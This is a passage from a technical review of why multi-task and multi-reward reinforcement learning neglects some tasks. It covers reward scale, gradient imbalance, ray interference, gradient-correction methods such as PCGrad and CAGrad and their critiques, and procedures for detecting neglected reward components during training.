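With the original rewards, the existing method learned nothing on at least half of the games. PopArt also gives each game its own value output, which adds some capacity. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers trained another agent with separate outputs but no rescaling. It did slightly worse than the existing method, so the gain came from the rescaling. On 30 three-dimensional tasks, PopArt produced a smaller gain, from 60.6 to 73.5 percent of human performance on average.

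These results show that reward size can cause severe neglect, but they don't measure N_k. The joint agent processed as many frames as 57 separate agents of an older type, DQN, and did better, but it also used a different learning algorithm. The frame count covers only one agent, although the researchers trained 24 to tune its settings. A median of 107 percent is also possible even with poor scores on up to 28 of the 57 games.

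For language models trained with GRPO, this particular cause has mostly gone, because rescaling one task's rewards leaves its advantages unchanged.

### Gradients of different sizes

Tasks can change the network by different amounts even when their advantages are on the same scale. A task's gradient is the list of parameter changes that would raise its reward fastest, and a longer gradient produces a larger update. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured these lengths at Meta in three language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained with GRPO and sampled every task with equal probability, so unequal amounts of data could not explain the imbalance in gradient length.

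One mixture contained programming (Code), number puzzles (Countdown), competition mathematics (MATH) and questions about financial tables (FinQA). In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of Code's gradient was up to 15 times that of MATH's. Another mixture contained two sets of hard mathematics problems and one of basic arithmetic. The squared length of the arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the others, so the gradient itself was up to 5.7 times as long.

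Large gradients would do no harm if they came from the tasks that had the most to learn. Wu and colleagues checked whether they did by comparing the average training reward shortly before and after a given step. Code had one of the lowest gains of the four tasks, and Arithmetic had the lowest gain of its group in the second half of training. But within a single task, larger gradients tended to go with larger gains.

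A simple formula shows why the squared gradient can track the remaining shortfall in reward within one task but not between tasks. Suppose a task's reward falls short of its maximum by h = ½·c·x², where x is the distance of a parameter from its best value and c describes how sharply the reward changes. The squared gradient is then c²x², or 2c·h. Within one task, c is constant, so the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to the shortfall. But if two tasks have the same shortfall and one has a c 33 times as large, its squared gradient is also 33 times as large, though it has no more reward to gain.

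Wu and colleagues found that the usual training statistics (the size of the advantages, the success rate and the length of the prompts or answers) did not predict which task had the largest gradients. For example, FinQA has long prompts and large gradients, but Arithmetic has the largest gradients in its group despite having the shortest prompts.

Size alone need not harm the weaker task. For a small step along the sum of two gradients, g_A and g_B, the reward on task B changes in proportion to

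|g_B|² + g_A·g_B

If the gradients are at right angles, the second term is zero and B improves as much as it would from its own gradient, however long A's is. The difference in length matters when the gradients point partly against each other. To this approximation, the combined update never lowers B's reward if the gradients are equally long, but if A's is 5.7 times as long, it does so at any angle beyond about 100 degrees. A cap on the length of the combined gradient can also hurt the weaker task, because it shrinks both tasks' contributions whenever the stronger one pushes the total over the limit. Wu and colleagues used a cap of 1. Lowering the learning rate to keep the stronger task stable has the same effect.

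To test whether gradient size is a useful guide, Wu and colleagues gave more training to the tasks with larger gradients, while keeping each task's share at 10 percent or more. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Task | Equal sampling | Sampling by gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 49.16 | 50.70 |
| Countdown | 59.00 | 53.00 |
| MATH | 71.00 | 69.60 |
| FinQA | 68.71 | 68.62 |
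| **Average of the four** | 61.97 | 60.48 |
| DeepScaleR (hard mathematics) | 41.40 | 34.20 |
| MATH | 68.40 | 64.20 |
| Arithmetic | 99.20 | 99.60 |
| **Average of the three** | 69.67 | 66.00 |

In the first mixture, nearly all of the loss comes from Countdown. Countdown and the four-task average both fell in all nine runs of this kind, which covered three models and three strengths of the sampling rule, so the six-point drop is less likely to be chance. Results were less consistent in the mathematics mixture, where the average fell slightly in the Llama model and rose from 63.33 to 64.20 in the smaller Qwen model. Wu and colleagues do not claim that sampling by gradient size is always worse.

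The experiment is good evidence that a large gradient is a poor reason to give a task more practice. It is weaker evidence that the imbalance under equal sampling does harm, because the experiment made the imbalance worse instead of removing it. A run with the gradients scaled to equal length would test that directly, and separate runs on each task would show how much performance there was to recover.

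### One task learns first and the others wait

In reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own training data, so it has more successes to reinforce on tasks where it already succeeds often. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what happens when this feedback combines with a shared network.

A small example of this interference has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is right in the first situation and action 2 in the second. The policy has a parameter for each situation and one shared parameter, which sets a general preference for action 1 over action 2. Every success in the first situation strengthens that preference, which makes errors in the second more likely.

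Let J1 and J2 be the success rates, and write a1 = J1(1 − J1) and a2 = J2(1 − J2). With very small steps and averages over unlimited samples, the success rates change at these speeds:

speed of J1 = 2·a1² − a1·a2
speed of J2 = 2·a2² − a1·a2

The first term in each line is the task's own learning, and the second is the damage through the shared preference. The damage is the same for both tasks, but the learning is much weaker for a task the agent rarely succeeds at. If the agent succeeds 30 percent of the time in the first situation and 5 percent in the second, a1 is 0.21 and a2 is 0.0475. J1 then rises at a rate of 0.078 and J2 falls at a rate of 0.005. The total goes up while performance on the second task gets worse, even though the network can represent a policy that is perfect at both.

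Success on the second task keeps falling as long as a2 is less than half of a1. Once the agent has nearly mastered the first task, a1 approaches zero and the decline stops, but by then the success rate on the second task may be close to zero. At a success rate of 1 percent, the second task improves about 640 times more slowly than at 50 percent, so the learning curve shows a long plateau that a developer could easily mistake for the end of training.

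Schaul and colleagues show that when an agent starts with low success on two tasks, one task improves while the other gets worse from more than half of the starting points, if these are spread evenly over all ratios of success on one task to success on the other. In simulations with eight tasks, the agent went through several plateaus, whose lengths grew exponentially. The plateaus disappeared when each task had its own network. They also disappeared when the agent learned from uniformly random actions, because a poor policy then no longer limited how many useful examples the agent saw.

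In this model, the agent learns the second task late, but training always reaches full success on both tasks if it runs long enough. Real runs have a fixed budget and finite samples, so the agent may never fully learn the second task.

The equations describe plain policy-gradient learning. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. With that division, performance on the second task falls in fewer cases, only when a2 is less than a quarter of a1. The example with 30 and 5 percent still meets this condition. Schaul and colleagues expect the effect to be common in deep reinforcement learning, but their exact results cover very small problems. Hu and colleagues report that multi-task agents settle early on easy tasks, which fits the theory but could have other causes.

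### The same input with different right answers

A network can also fail because its input doesn't identify the current task. *Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simulated pendulum. One task rewarded the agent for holding the pendulum at +90 degrees and the other at −90 degrees. The agent received the pendulum's position and speed but no task label, and it learned from a shared store of past experience. It ended up holding the pendulum at 0 degrees, which is halfway between the goals and wrong for both tasks.

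Tasks that share a network interfere because the network stores only one estimate of how good each action is in each situation. If a push to the right earns a high return in one task and a low return in the other, the best single estimate is the average. A larger network would compute that average more exactly, and longer training would not change it. Kessler and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a classifier to name the top digit in an image of two digits and then the bottom one, with no input indicating which digit to name.

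They also used sets of five small mazes in which the first view often looks the same but the wall's opening is in a different place. The second set includes two mazes with a locked door. The table shows median scores, where 1 is close to the maximum.

| Agent | Five mazes | Five mazes, two with a door |
|---|---|---|
| One output for all tasks, shared store of experience | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Separate output per task, told the task | 0.85 | 0.60 |
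| Separate output per task, has to work out the task | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Separate output and separate store per task | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All of these agents learned the tasks one after another, in repeated rounds, so some of the losses reflect forgetting. But forgetting is unlikely to explain the gap between the agents in the first and last rows, because both kept the data from every task. They differ in that only one of them can give a different answer for each task.

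An agent can avoid this interference if it can distinguish the tasks, and many agents can. The PopArt agent gets no label for the game it is playing, but Pong and Ms. Pac-Man look completely different on screen. A language model can usually distinguish a coding question from a request for a poem. The risk is greater when similar prompts come with different rewards. Meta's experiment with heart reactions used a separate set of prompts for each reward. If the model could not distinguish prompts scored for hearts from those scored for helpfulness, it had to find one style of answer for both.

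### When tasks help each other

Joint training can also teach a network more about a task than practice on that task alone. The clearest cases in *To Mix or To Merge* come from its expert models, each trained on a single domain. Training on mathematics raised the GPQA-Diamond science score from 42.68 to 58.46, while training on science raised it only to 53.79. The researchers suggest that these science questions require more reasoning and calculation than knowledge. Training on following instructions raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.04 to 67.81.

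Tool use was different. Training on any one of the other four domains alone changed the tool-use score by no more than about half a point, presumably because none of them involves calling tools. But the joint model scored 1.6 points higher than the tool-use expert. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that skills from other domains become useful once the model also has practice with tools. A gain of 1.6 points on one benchmark is weak evidence for this, but it does show that joint training may not harm a domain even when training on the others alone doesn't help it.

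Game agents provide a stronger example of one task speeding up others that share its network. The PopArt paper added a task called pixel control, which is unrelated to the score and is meant to help the network form a useful representation of what it sees. On the 30 three-dimensional tasks, the agent with this extra task needed about 2 billion frames to match the performance that the agent without it reached after 10 billion.

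Under some conditions, an algorithm can guarantee that sharing data between tasks will not make learning any one of them much harder. In *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2013) consider an agent that faces a long series of tasks, each belonging to one of a few hidden types. Their algorithm learns the first tasks separately and groups those that behave alike. On each later task, it tests which known type fits and reuses that type's data once it has identified the type with high confidence. Until then, it learns the task much as it would have without the earlier ones.

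Brunskill and Li count mistakes, which are steps on which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best one. They prove that, with high probability, the number of mistakes per task is at worst comparable to the single-task algorithm's, apart from logarithmic factors, and it can be much lower. The number of mistakes on a later task depends on the number of types of task and on how long it takes to move around the environment, and no longer on the number of situations and actions. Their test had 100 combinations of situation and action but only three types of task.

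The proof needs five assumptions:

- Every type of task turns up with at least some minimum probability.
- The agent knows an upper limit on the number of types.
- Any two types differ by a known minimum amount in at least one situation.
- The agent can get from any situation to any other within a known average number of steps.
- Each task lasts long enough for the agent to identify its type.

A developer could hardly verify most of these for a language model. The larger obstacle is that the guarantee relies on the algorithm keeping a separate table of observations for each type, so learning about one type cannot overwrite what it has stored about another. A shared neural network has no such separation, so the guarantee does not carry over to it.

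## Does correcting conflicting gradients work better than a plain sum?

Several algorithms alter the tasks' gradients before adding them up, so that an update for one task is less likely to damage another. Their developers report large gains, especially on simulated robots, but other researchers found that most of these gains disappear when the plain sum is tuned as carefully. The best recent evidence for correcting gradients comes from robots that learn from many reward components at once, but only one team ran those experiments.

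### A conflict between two gradients

For a small step of size t in direction d, the reward on task k changes by about t·(g_k·d), where g_k is the task's gradient. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees and its cosine is below zero:

cos φ = (g1·g2) / (|g1|·|g2|)

Suppose a network has only two parameters, and its reward gradients are g1 = (10, 0) for task 1 and g2 = (−1, 1) for task 2. Their inner product is −10, and the angle between them is 135 degrees (cosine −0.71). The gradients sum to (9, 1). A small step in that direction changes the reward on task 1 in proportion to 10·9 + 0·1 = 90, and the reward on task 2 in proportion to −1·9 + 1·1 = −8. The total reward therefore rises even though task 2 gets worse.

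PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is the best-known remedy. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g1' = g1 − (g1·g2 / |g2|²)·g2 = (10, 0) + 5·(−1, 1) = (5, 5)
g2' = g2 − (g1·g2 / |g1|²)·g1 = (−1, 1) + 0.1·(10, 0) = (0, 1)

The corrected gradients sum to (5, 6). A small step in this direction helps both tasks, by 50 and 1. PCGrad leaves gradients that don't conflict unchanged. With more than two tasks, it corrects each gradient against the others one at a time in random order, and a later correction can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

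Scaling both gradients to length 1 also repairs this step. The gradients become (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their sum, (0.29, 0.71), helps both tasks even though the angle between them is still 135 degrees. We therefore can't tell from PCGrad's success on a case like this whether the conflict or the difference in length caused the problem.

### What later methods optimise

CAGrad looks for the update that does the most for the worst-off task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, start from the average gradient g0 and choose the direction d that solves

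maximise the smallest of g1·d, ..., gn·d, subject to |d − g0| ≤ c·|g0|

The constant c sets how far the update can differ from the average. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary training on the average. In the example above, c = 0.5 reduces the harm to task 2 but is too small to prevent it.

In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022), Navon, Shamsian and colleagues treat the update as a bargain between the tasks. Their method, Nash-MTL, chooses the update using a solution that John Nash proposed for bargaining problems. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) explains that this means maximising the sum of log(g_k·d), or equivalently the product of the tasks' gains, g_k·d. Multiplying one task's reward by ten multiplies every possible product by ten, so the best direction doesn't change. With two tasks, the solution points in the same direction as the sum of the unit-length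 gradients.

The table compares steps of length 1 in the example. The last column gives each method's effective weight on g2 per unit of weight on g1.

| Method | Change on task 1 | Change on task 2 | Relative weight on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +9.94 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | +8.10 | −0.22 | 4.2 |
| PCGrad | +6.40 | +0.13 | 5.5 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.9 | +4.32 | +0.47 | 6.8 |
| Unit-length gradients or Nash-MTL | +3.83 | +0.54 | 7.1 |

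Each method's update is a weighted sum of the original gradients. Here, weighting task 2 between 5 and 10 times as heavily as task 1 would help both tasks, so a developer could do as well with a fixed weight of 7. The special methods instead recalculate the weights at every step. They are worth using only if the best weights change a lot during training or are hard to find by trial and error.

Conflict is easier to distinguish from imbalance when there are many tasks. Suppose ten tasks have gradients of equal length. Nine point the same way, and the tenth is at 120 degrees to them. The plain sum changes the tenth task's reward in proportion to 9·(−0.5) + 1 = −3.5. Scaling the gradients to equal length doesn't help, since they already are, but PCGrad turns the loss into a gain of 0.75 on the same scale. To show the value of removing conflict, an experiment should therefore compare PCGrad with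 a plain sum of gradients scaled to equal length.

### When a conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do harm when one is also much longer than the other and the reward has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly along the step. They call the combination of these three conditions the "tragic triad". If the steps are small enough, averaging conflicting gradients is still the right way to raise the average reward.

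Suppose a step of length s changes the reward on task 1 by 10·s − 50·s². For a step of 0.2, the gradient predicts a gain of 2, but curvature reduces the true gain to 0. If the same step harms task 2, that harm comes with no benefit to task 1.

For two tasks, Yu and colleagues prove that one PCGrad step produces at least as good a total as one plain step if the gradients conflict enough and differ enough in length, and the curvature and learning rate are high enough. The learning rate must be at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower limit on the curvature along the plain step. This weakens the result, because a plain step that large doesn't raise the total if the curvature is roughly constant. The proof thus shows that PCGrad can beat a plain sum whose learning rate is too high, a problem a developer could also fix by lowering the rate. PCGrad may still do better under other conditions, which the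 theorem doesn't rule out.

Yu and colleagues also prove that with two tasks, convex objectives and a small learning rate, PCGrad eventually either reaches the best total or stops where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The cleaning robot that divides an hour between dishes and floor shows why stopping there can be a problem. Its only parameter is the share of time for dishes, so the two gradients are opposed at every setting. PCGrad removes both completely, and the robot keeps whatever division it started with, even a bad one. Yu and colleagues respond that gradient estimates in real training are noisy and unlikely to be exactly opposed.

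CAGrad avoids this dependence on the starting point. With c below 1, it converges to a point where the gradient of the average reward is zero, as ordinary training does. So it offers a component no lasting protection if the average is highest when that component is neglected. It can help only if the plain sum would have ended at a worse point or taken much longer.

### Large gains on simulated robots

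Most of the reinforcement-learning evidence comes from Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks. The experiments train one agent on 10 or 50 tasks with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience. The CAGrad paper reports these average success rates over ten runs:

| Method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, one shared network | 49% | 36% |
| Plain sum, separate output for each task | 61% | 45% |
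| PCGrad | 72% | 50% |
| CAGrad | 83% | 52% |
| A separate agent for each task | 90% | 74% |

On 10 tasks, CAGrad closed most of the gap between the plain sum and separate agents. On 50 tasks, it closed less than half of the gap, leaving 22 points.

Yu and colleagues had reported a still better result for PCGrad, which in their experiments solved all 10 tasks and about 70 percent of the 50. PCGrad changes both the length and the direction of the gradients. To find out which change mattered, they trained one agent with only the new length and another with only the new direction. Both did worse than an agent trained with full PCGrad, and the one with only the new length did much worse. This is the most direct evidence that removing conflict does more than rebalance the tasks.

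The same method on the same 50 tasks scored about 70 percent in one paper and 50 percent in another. Differences in setup can evidently matter as much as the choice between PCGrad and CAGrad.

### The plain sum catches up

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the Meta-World comparison with a better-tuned plain sum. They gave it a larger store of past experience, penalised large parameters in the policy network, and changed how the training code normalised rewards. The earlier code rescaled each reward by a moving average before storing it, so similar experiences could end up with very different rewards. Kurin and colleagues stored the raw rewards and normalised them only when drawing a training batch.

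With these changes, no special method did significantly better than the plain sum on 10 or 50 tasks, though PCGrad's average was slightly higher on 50. Kurin and colleagues suspect that PCGrad was evening out differences in the size of the tasks' returns, and expect that PopArt would have the same effect. These results show that the large gains in earlier work depended on a weak baseline, but they don't prove that the methods are equal.

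The baseline was a plain sum of normalised rewards, so it already corrected one source of imbalance. The result is therefore consistent with unequal scales causing much of the harm that Yu and colleagues attributed to conflict. It also makes their test of gradient length against gradient direction less persuasive, because that test used the older setup.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reach a similar conclusion from supervised learning, in which a network learns from fixed examples with known answers. They trained small translation models from English into French and a second language. With the plain method they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine fixed weightings of the two languages and six learning rates. For both French and Chinese and French and German, PCGrad and the other special methods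 only reached compromises that some fixed weighting could also reach. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned barely changed during training, so in practice the methods behaved like fixed weightings.

With French and Romanian, the best fixed weights did significantly better than the special methods, which ended up weighting the two languages nearly equally. Romanian had about 610,000 training examples and French almost 41 million. Weights of about 0.3 on Romanian and 0.7 on French gave the best results for both languages on new text.

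Kurin and colleagues defend a baseline that gives every task the same weight, while Xin and colleagues defend one that searches for the best weights. The search is practical with two tasks, but with five tasks, steps of 0.1 produce 126 combinations, and each needs at least one training run. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their grid search takes too much computation to be practical. A method that finds reasonable weights in one run could take much less computation than a full search, even if the search would match its results.

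### Tuning, regularisation and cost

Tuning can make a new method look better than the baseline when researchers try more settings for it, or when the few settings they try happen to suit it. Xin and colleagues simulated the common practice of trying three widely spaced learning rates and reporting the best result. Changing which three rates were tried made results vary six to seven times as much as rerunning the best setting with different random seeds did. Repeating an experiment with several seeds, as the Meta-World studies did, therefore misses much of the uncertainty.

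Papers report different errors for PCGrad on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Yu and colleagues gave its average error as 8.69 percent. Xin and colleagues measured 9.35 percent for PCGrad and 9.23 percent for the plain sum on the test images. On the validation images, which they used to choose settings, the error was 8.89 percent for PCGrad and 8.73 percent for the plain sum. They suspect that many published figures come from validation images, which would make those figures look too good.

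Kurin and colleagues also argue that the special methods' gains in supervised learning come partly from regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. When they removed the usual regularisation from the CelebA experiment, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the special methods did, but stopping its training earlier was enough to match their performance. Randomly dropping parts of the gradients also worked about as well as GradDrop, which chooses the parts to drop by looking for conflicts. It is less obvious why regularisation should matter for an agent that keeps collecting new data, though a penalty on large parameters did raise the plain sum's average on Meta-World too.

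Another reason to try the plain sum first is that it trains faster. Summing the rewards takes one backward pass through the network, the calculation that yields the gradient, while PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every task. On CelebA, where every photograph has all 40 labels, PCGrad was about 35 times slower. On the 50 Meta-World tasks, a plain run took about 15 hours and PCGrad took more than a week. The slowdown is smaller with two tasks, but the extra computation can still be put to better use. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiment, computing separate gradients cut training from about 12 steps a second to 5. With the plain sum, they could make the network four times as deep and train at a speed similar to the slower method's, and the deeper network improved results for both languages.

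### Does the criticism apply to reinforcement learning?

Xin and colleagues leave this question open, because all their experiments were supervised. A translation model that gets worse at Romanian for a while still sees the same Romanian examples, but an agent that gets worse at a task also produces fewer successes to learn from. This feedback causes the long plateaus that Schaul and colleagues analysed. A few harmful steps could therefore set an agent back more than a translation model, and preventing them could be more useful.

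Kurin and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with only one algorithm on one family of tasks. They chose their settings on 10 tasks and reused them for 50, because tuning a method that needs a week per run would have been impractical. This might have disadvantaged either gradient correction or the plain sum.

The average success rates on Meta-World don't measure neglect directly. A plain sum and PCGrad could have the same average even if the agent neglects more tasks under one than the other, so comparing neglect would require results for each task.

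### Many reward components on one robot

The methods so far were mainly designed for separate tasks. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) applied PCGrad to the components of one blended reward. Its method, GCR-PPO, modifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each component, it predicts the usual result and computes an advantage and a gradient. It then resolves conflicts between the gradients and adds them.

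GCR-PPO also ranks the reward components. Those that reward the task itself, such as running forward, take priority over regularisers, such as a penalty on motor torque that keeps the movement realistic. When the two conflict, GCR-PPO changes only the regulariser's gradient. In the two-parameter example, suppose g1 is the task's gradient and g2 is the regulariser's. The update becomes (10, 0) + (0, 1) = (10, 1), which lowers the regulariser's reward in proportion to 9, compared with 8 under the plain sum. The rule thus protects the components that the designer ranked higher, but it can reduce the others more than the plain sum would.

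Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 simulated robot tasks from IsaacLab, with ten runs per task. GCR-PPO's total reward was 4.6 percent higher on average, with each difference calculated as a percentage of the midpoint between the two results. GCR-PPO did better on 10 of the 13 tasks.

Two tasks account for most of the average improvement. Mean reward rose from 277 to 330 on one humanoid task and from 23 to 33 on a task for the robot Digit. The average improvement over the other 11 tasks was about 0.6 percent. Four improvements and one decline were statistically significant when tested separately, but only the humanoid result would remain significant after a standard correction for 13 comparisons.

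Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict. Munn and colleagues counted how many pairs of components had gradients more than 90 degrees apart during training. Ranking the tasks by this count gave fairly similar results to ranking them by improvement, with a Spearman correlation of 0.736 (1 would be perfect agreement). This fits the idea that GCR-PPO works by resolving conflict. But the count also tends to grow with the number of components, so the correlation could partly reflect some other difficulty of rewards with many parts.

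In an experiment more relevant to neglect, Munn and colleagues gave a running humanoid up to four extra goals, such as a certain stride length or hip height, and added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever the robot was within the target range. As goals accumulated, ordinary PPO tended to settle on behaviour that optimised a single term, while GCR-PPO more often satisfied several compatible goals. GCR-PPO earned a higher total reward in all 74 combinations of running goals, by 79.7 percent on average. On a throwing task with up to six extra goals, its total was higher in 73 of 99 combinations, but the average gain was only 2.6 percent.

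These results help to identify the cause. Both methods were trained to maximise the same sum of rewards, and GCR-PPO found policies with a higher sum. In the running task, the behaviour that PPO learned therefore didn't give the highest possible sum, and PPO failed to find a better policy.

Munn and colleagues also tested which parts of GCR-PPO were responsible:

| Version, compared with ordinary PPO | 13 IsaacLab tasks | Running with extra goals | Throwing with extra goals |
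|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict removal without priorities | +4.8% | +30.5% | −65.0% |
| GCR-PPO, with priorities | +4.6% | +79.7% | +2.6% |

A version of GCR-PPO with separate predictions but no conflict removal gained 2.1 percent on the IsaacLab tasks, so better estimates may account for almost half of the improvement there. On the tasks with extra goals, it did 12 percent worse than PPO on average. Treating all components equally, as PCGrad does, caused a severe loss on throwing. Much of GCR-PPO's advantage therefore came from specifying which components mattered most.

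The comparison kept the original reward weights for both methods, so Xin and colleagues' objection that PPO might have found the same policies with different weights still applies. Correcting the gradients added a modest amount of training time. Training steps took at most 54 percent longer, and the largest increase added about 47 minutes to a run. Munn and colleagues also report more variation between runs, so a developer may need several attempts to benefit.

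### Conflict in language models

Evidence on language models is less settled. Wu and colleagues, who measured the unequal gradients at Meta, call for gradient-level corrections but did not test any. They measured the gradients' lengths, which don't show how often the gradients conflict.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives a reason to expect less conflict under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. GRPO's advantages within a group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the answers in the group share cancels out. Only the differences between answers can then interfere with another task. This reduces interference, but what remains may still be harmful.

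*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) describes conflict as a limit on training across several domains. It applies PCGrad separately to each module (building block) of the network because conflicts vary widely in frequency and size between modules. Suppose the inner product of two tasks' gradients is −10 in one module and +4 in another. Ordinary PCGrad uses the total, −6, so it would alter the gradients in both modules, although the tasks agree in the second. If the values were −4 and +10, the total would be +6, so ordinary PCGrad would leave the conflict in the first module uncorrected.

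Other methods address conflicts within a single task. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) attributes GRPO's instability to a conflict between earning more reward and staying close to the reference model. It replaces PCGrad's fixed projection with a probabilistic one. *MCPDisCo* (2026) uses PCGrad's two-way projection to train agents that call software tools. It cautions that the projection describes only the effect of very small steps. Real training takes larger steps from noisy gradient estimates, so a component can still fall after the correction, and later gradients may conflict again.

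These proposals need to be tested the way Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues tested earlier methods, against a plain run whose sampling shares and learning rate have been tuned equally. The possible gain will also vary. In *To Mix or To Merge*, ordinary joint training already beat the separate experts on six of nine benchmarks, so correcting gradients could have recovered little lost performance. *One Step, One Lead* reports larger drops in performance, which would make a better test. Memory is a practical obstacle, because storing each task's gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

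## How can a neglected component be detected during training?

A developer can detect a neglected component by recording every component separately and comparing it with the model's score before training. The reward code already computes the separate scores before adding them up, so recording them costs almost nothing. It takes more work to find out whether a fall is real and what caused it. A full procedure has five steps:

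1. Record each component before weighting, separately for every task.
2. Record how much each component varies within a group of answers, how often it doesn't vary at all, and its worst scores.
3. Compare each component with the starting model and with a policy trained on that component alone.
4. Test the model on questions it has not trained on, using a measure that is not part of the reward.
5. Set a minimum for each component, and stop the run if the model falls below it.

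### What to record

The scores should be unweighted because developers sometimes change the weights during a run. Suppose the share of short answers falls from 80 to 50 percent while the weight on brevity rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The weighted score rises from 0.16 to 0.20, although the model has become worse at keeping its answers short.

Recording the score for each task separately shows failures that an average hides. At one checkpoint, Verma's search agent averaged 28.2 percent on six sets of questions. It got 61.1 percent of TriviaQA questions right but none of those in MuSiQue, which require several linked searches. A later version scored 6.7 percent on MuSiQue, but that is only two or three correct answers out of about 36 questions.

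Under GRPO, a component influences the updates in proportion to its weight times its spread within a group, so the developer needs to record each component's spread as well as its average. The developer also needs to record the share of groups with no spread for each component, because that share can be low for the total reward but high for one component. Suppose 90 percent of answers have the right format, 2 percent are correct, and each group has 16 answers. If all questions are equally hard and the two scores are independent, the total is constant in about 13 percent of groups, but correctness is constant in 72 percent. It helps to count all-wrong and all-correct groups separately, because correctness has no spread in either case, but a growing number of all-wrong groups is a warning sign, while more all-correct groups are usually good news.

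For a pass-or-fail component, the developer should also record the quantity being tested, such as the number of tokens in each answer. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length score was near perfect even as the longest answers grew much longer.

Verma recommends storing the full text of answers with their component scores and the version of the reward code, so that a developer who later finds a bug can rescore old answers without repeating the run. If there is too much text to store, Verma suggests keeping all test answers and a sample of the training answers. In Verma's setup, the reward function received only the finished text and the reference answer, so it had to reconstruct the agent's searches from the text. With this design, a parsing error can distort several components at once and look like a failure to learn.

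### What to compare the scores with

The comparison with the starting model matters because a rising curve may only be a recovery from an earlier drop. In Liu and colleagues' run on their smallest model, a chart that began at step 100 would have missed the initial drop in correctness and shown the few hundred steps of improvement that followed.

Developers need to test the original and trained models under the same conditions. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that seemed to gain 16.7 points from training when it always chose the most probable next token. With extended reasoning switched on, the trained model scored 23.6 points lower than the original. A developer who tested the two models in different modes could have misjudged the effect of training.

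Training a policy on one component alone shows how much the network can improve on that component from the same starting point. Suppose a component's score starts at 40 percent and reaches 42 percent in the run on the blended reward. If a run on that component alone reaches only 43 percent, the component is hard to learn, and the other rewards are probably not the cause of the small gain. If it reaches 75 percent, the blended reward or the joint training is limiting improvement on the component.

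Training a policy on one component alone gives an upper reference point for that component's score. This score is seldom a reasonable target, because the policy could sacrifice everything else to reach it. A model rewarded only for brevity might answer every question with one word. Each comparison also requires another training run, so a developer would normally start with the component that has stalled.

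### Testing with a second measure

Training scores can rise because a model has memorised its training questions or found a flaw in the reward. Testing on new questions helps to detect memorisation, and scoring with an independent measure helps to detect a flaw in the reward. Changing the questions and the measure at the same time makes the result hard to interpret, as it did with the search agent.

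It is better to score both the training questions and new questions with both the component and an independent measure. If the component's score rises on training questions but falls on new ones, the model has probably fitted its training questions too closely. If the component's score also rises on new questions while the independent measure falls, the model is more likely exploiting the component.

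The second measure must not have the same weakness as the first. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update shared the reward's weakness because they relied partly on the same kind of feedback.

### How many test questions are enough?

A drop on a small test may be due to chance. The search agent's accuracy fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent, a difference of 6.9 points. Treating each figure as a simple proportion from n separate questions, the standard error of the difference is

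SE = √(0.268·0.732/n + 0.199·0.801/n)

The standard error is the typical size of a difference caused by the choice of questions alone. The last column below gives the chance that a test would find the difference significant at the usual 5 percent level if these were the true accuracies.

| Questions per checkpoint | Standard error | Fall, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
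| 36 | 9.9 points | 0.7 | 10% |
| 216 | 4.1 points | 1.7 | 40% |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 2.6 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 3.7 | 96% |

On a test of 36 questions, the fall amounts to two or three answers, and a developer would usually miss it. On a test of 500 questions, the same drop in score is unlikely to be chance. These test sizes are only illustrations, because the agent's published scores are averages over several sets of questions.

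Giving both checkpoints the same questions makes the test more sensitive. With 500 questions, a fall of 6.9 points is a net loss of about 35 correct answers. If the later checkpoint gets 55 questions wrong that the earlier one got right, and 20 right that the earlier one got wrong, their results differ on 75 questions and the net loss is 35/√75, or about 4.0 standard errors. If those counts are 95 and 60, the net loss is still 35, but that is only 2.8 standard errors. Verma recommends paired tests, such as McNemar's test, whenever two models answer the same questions.

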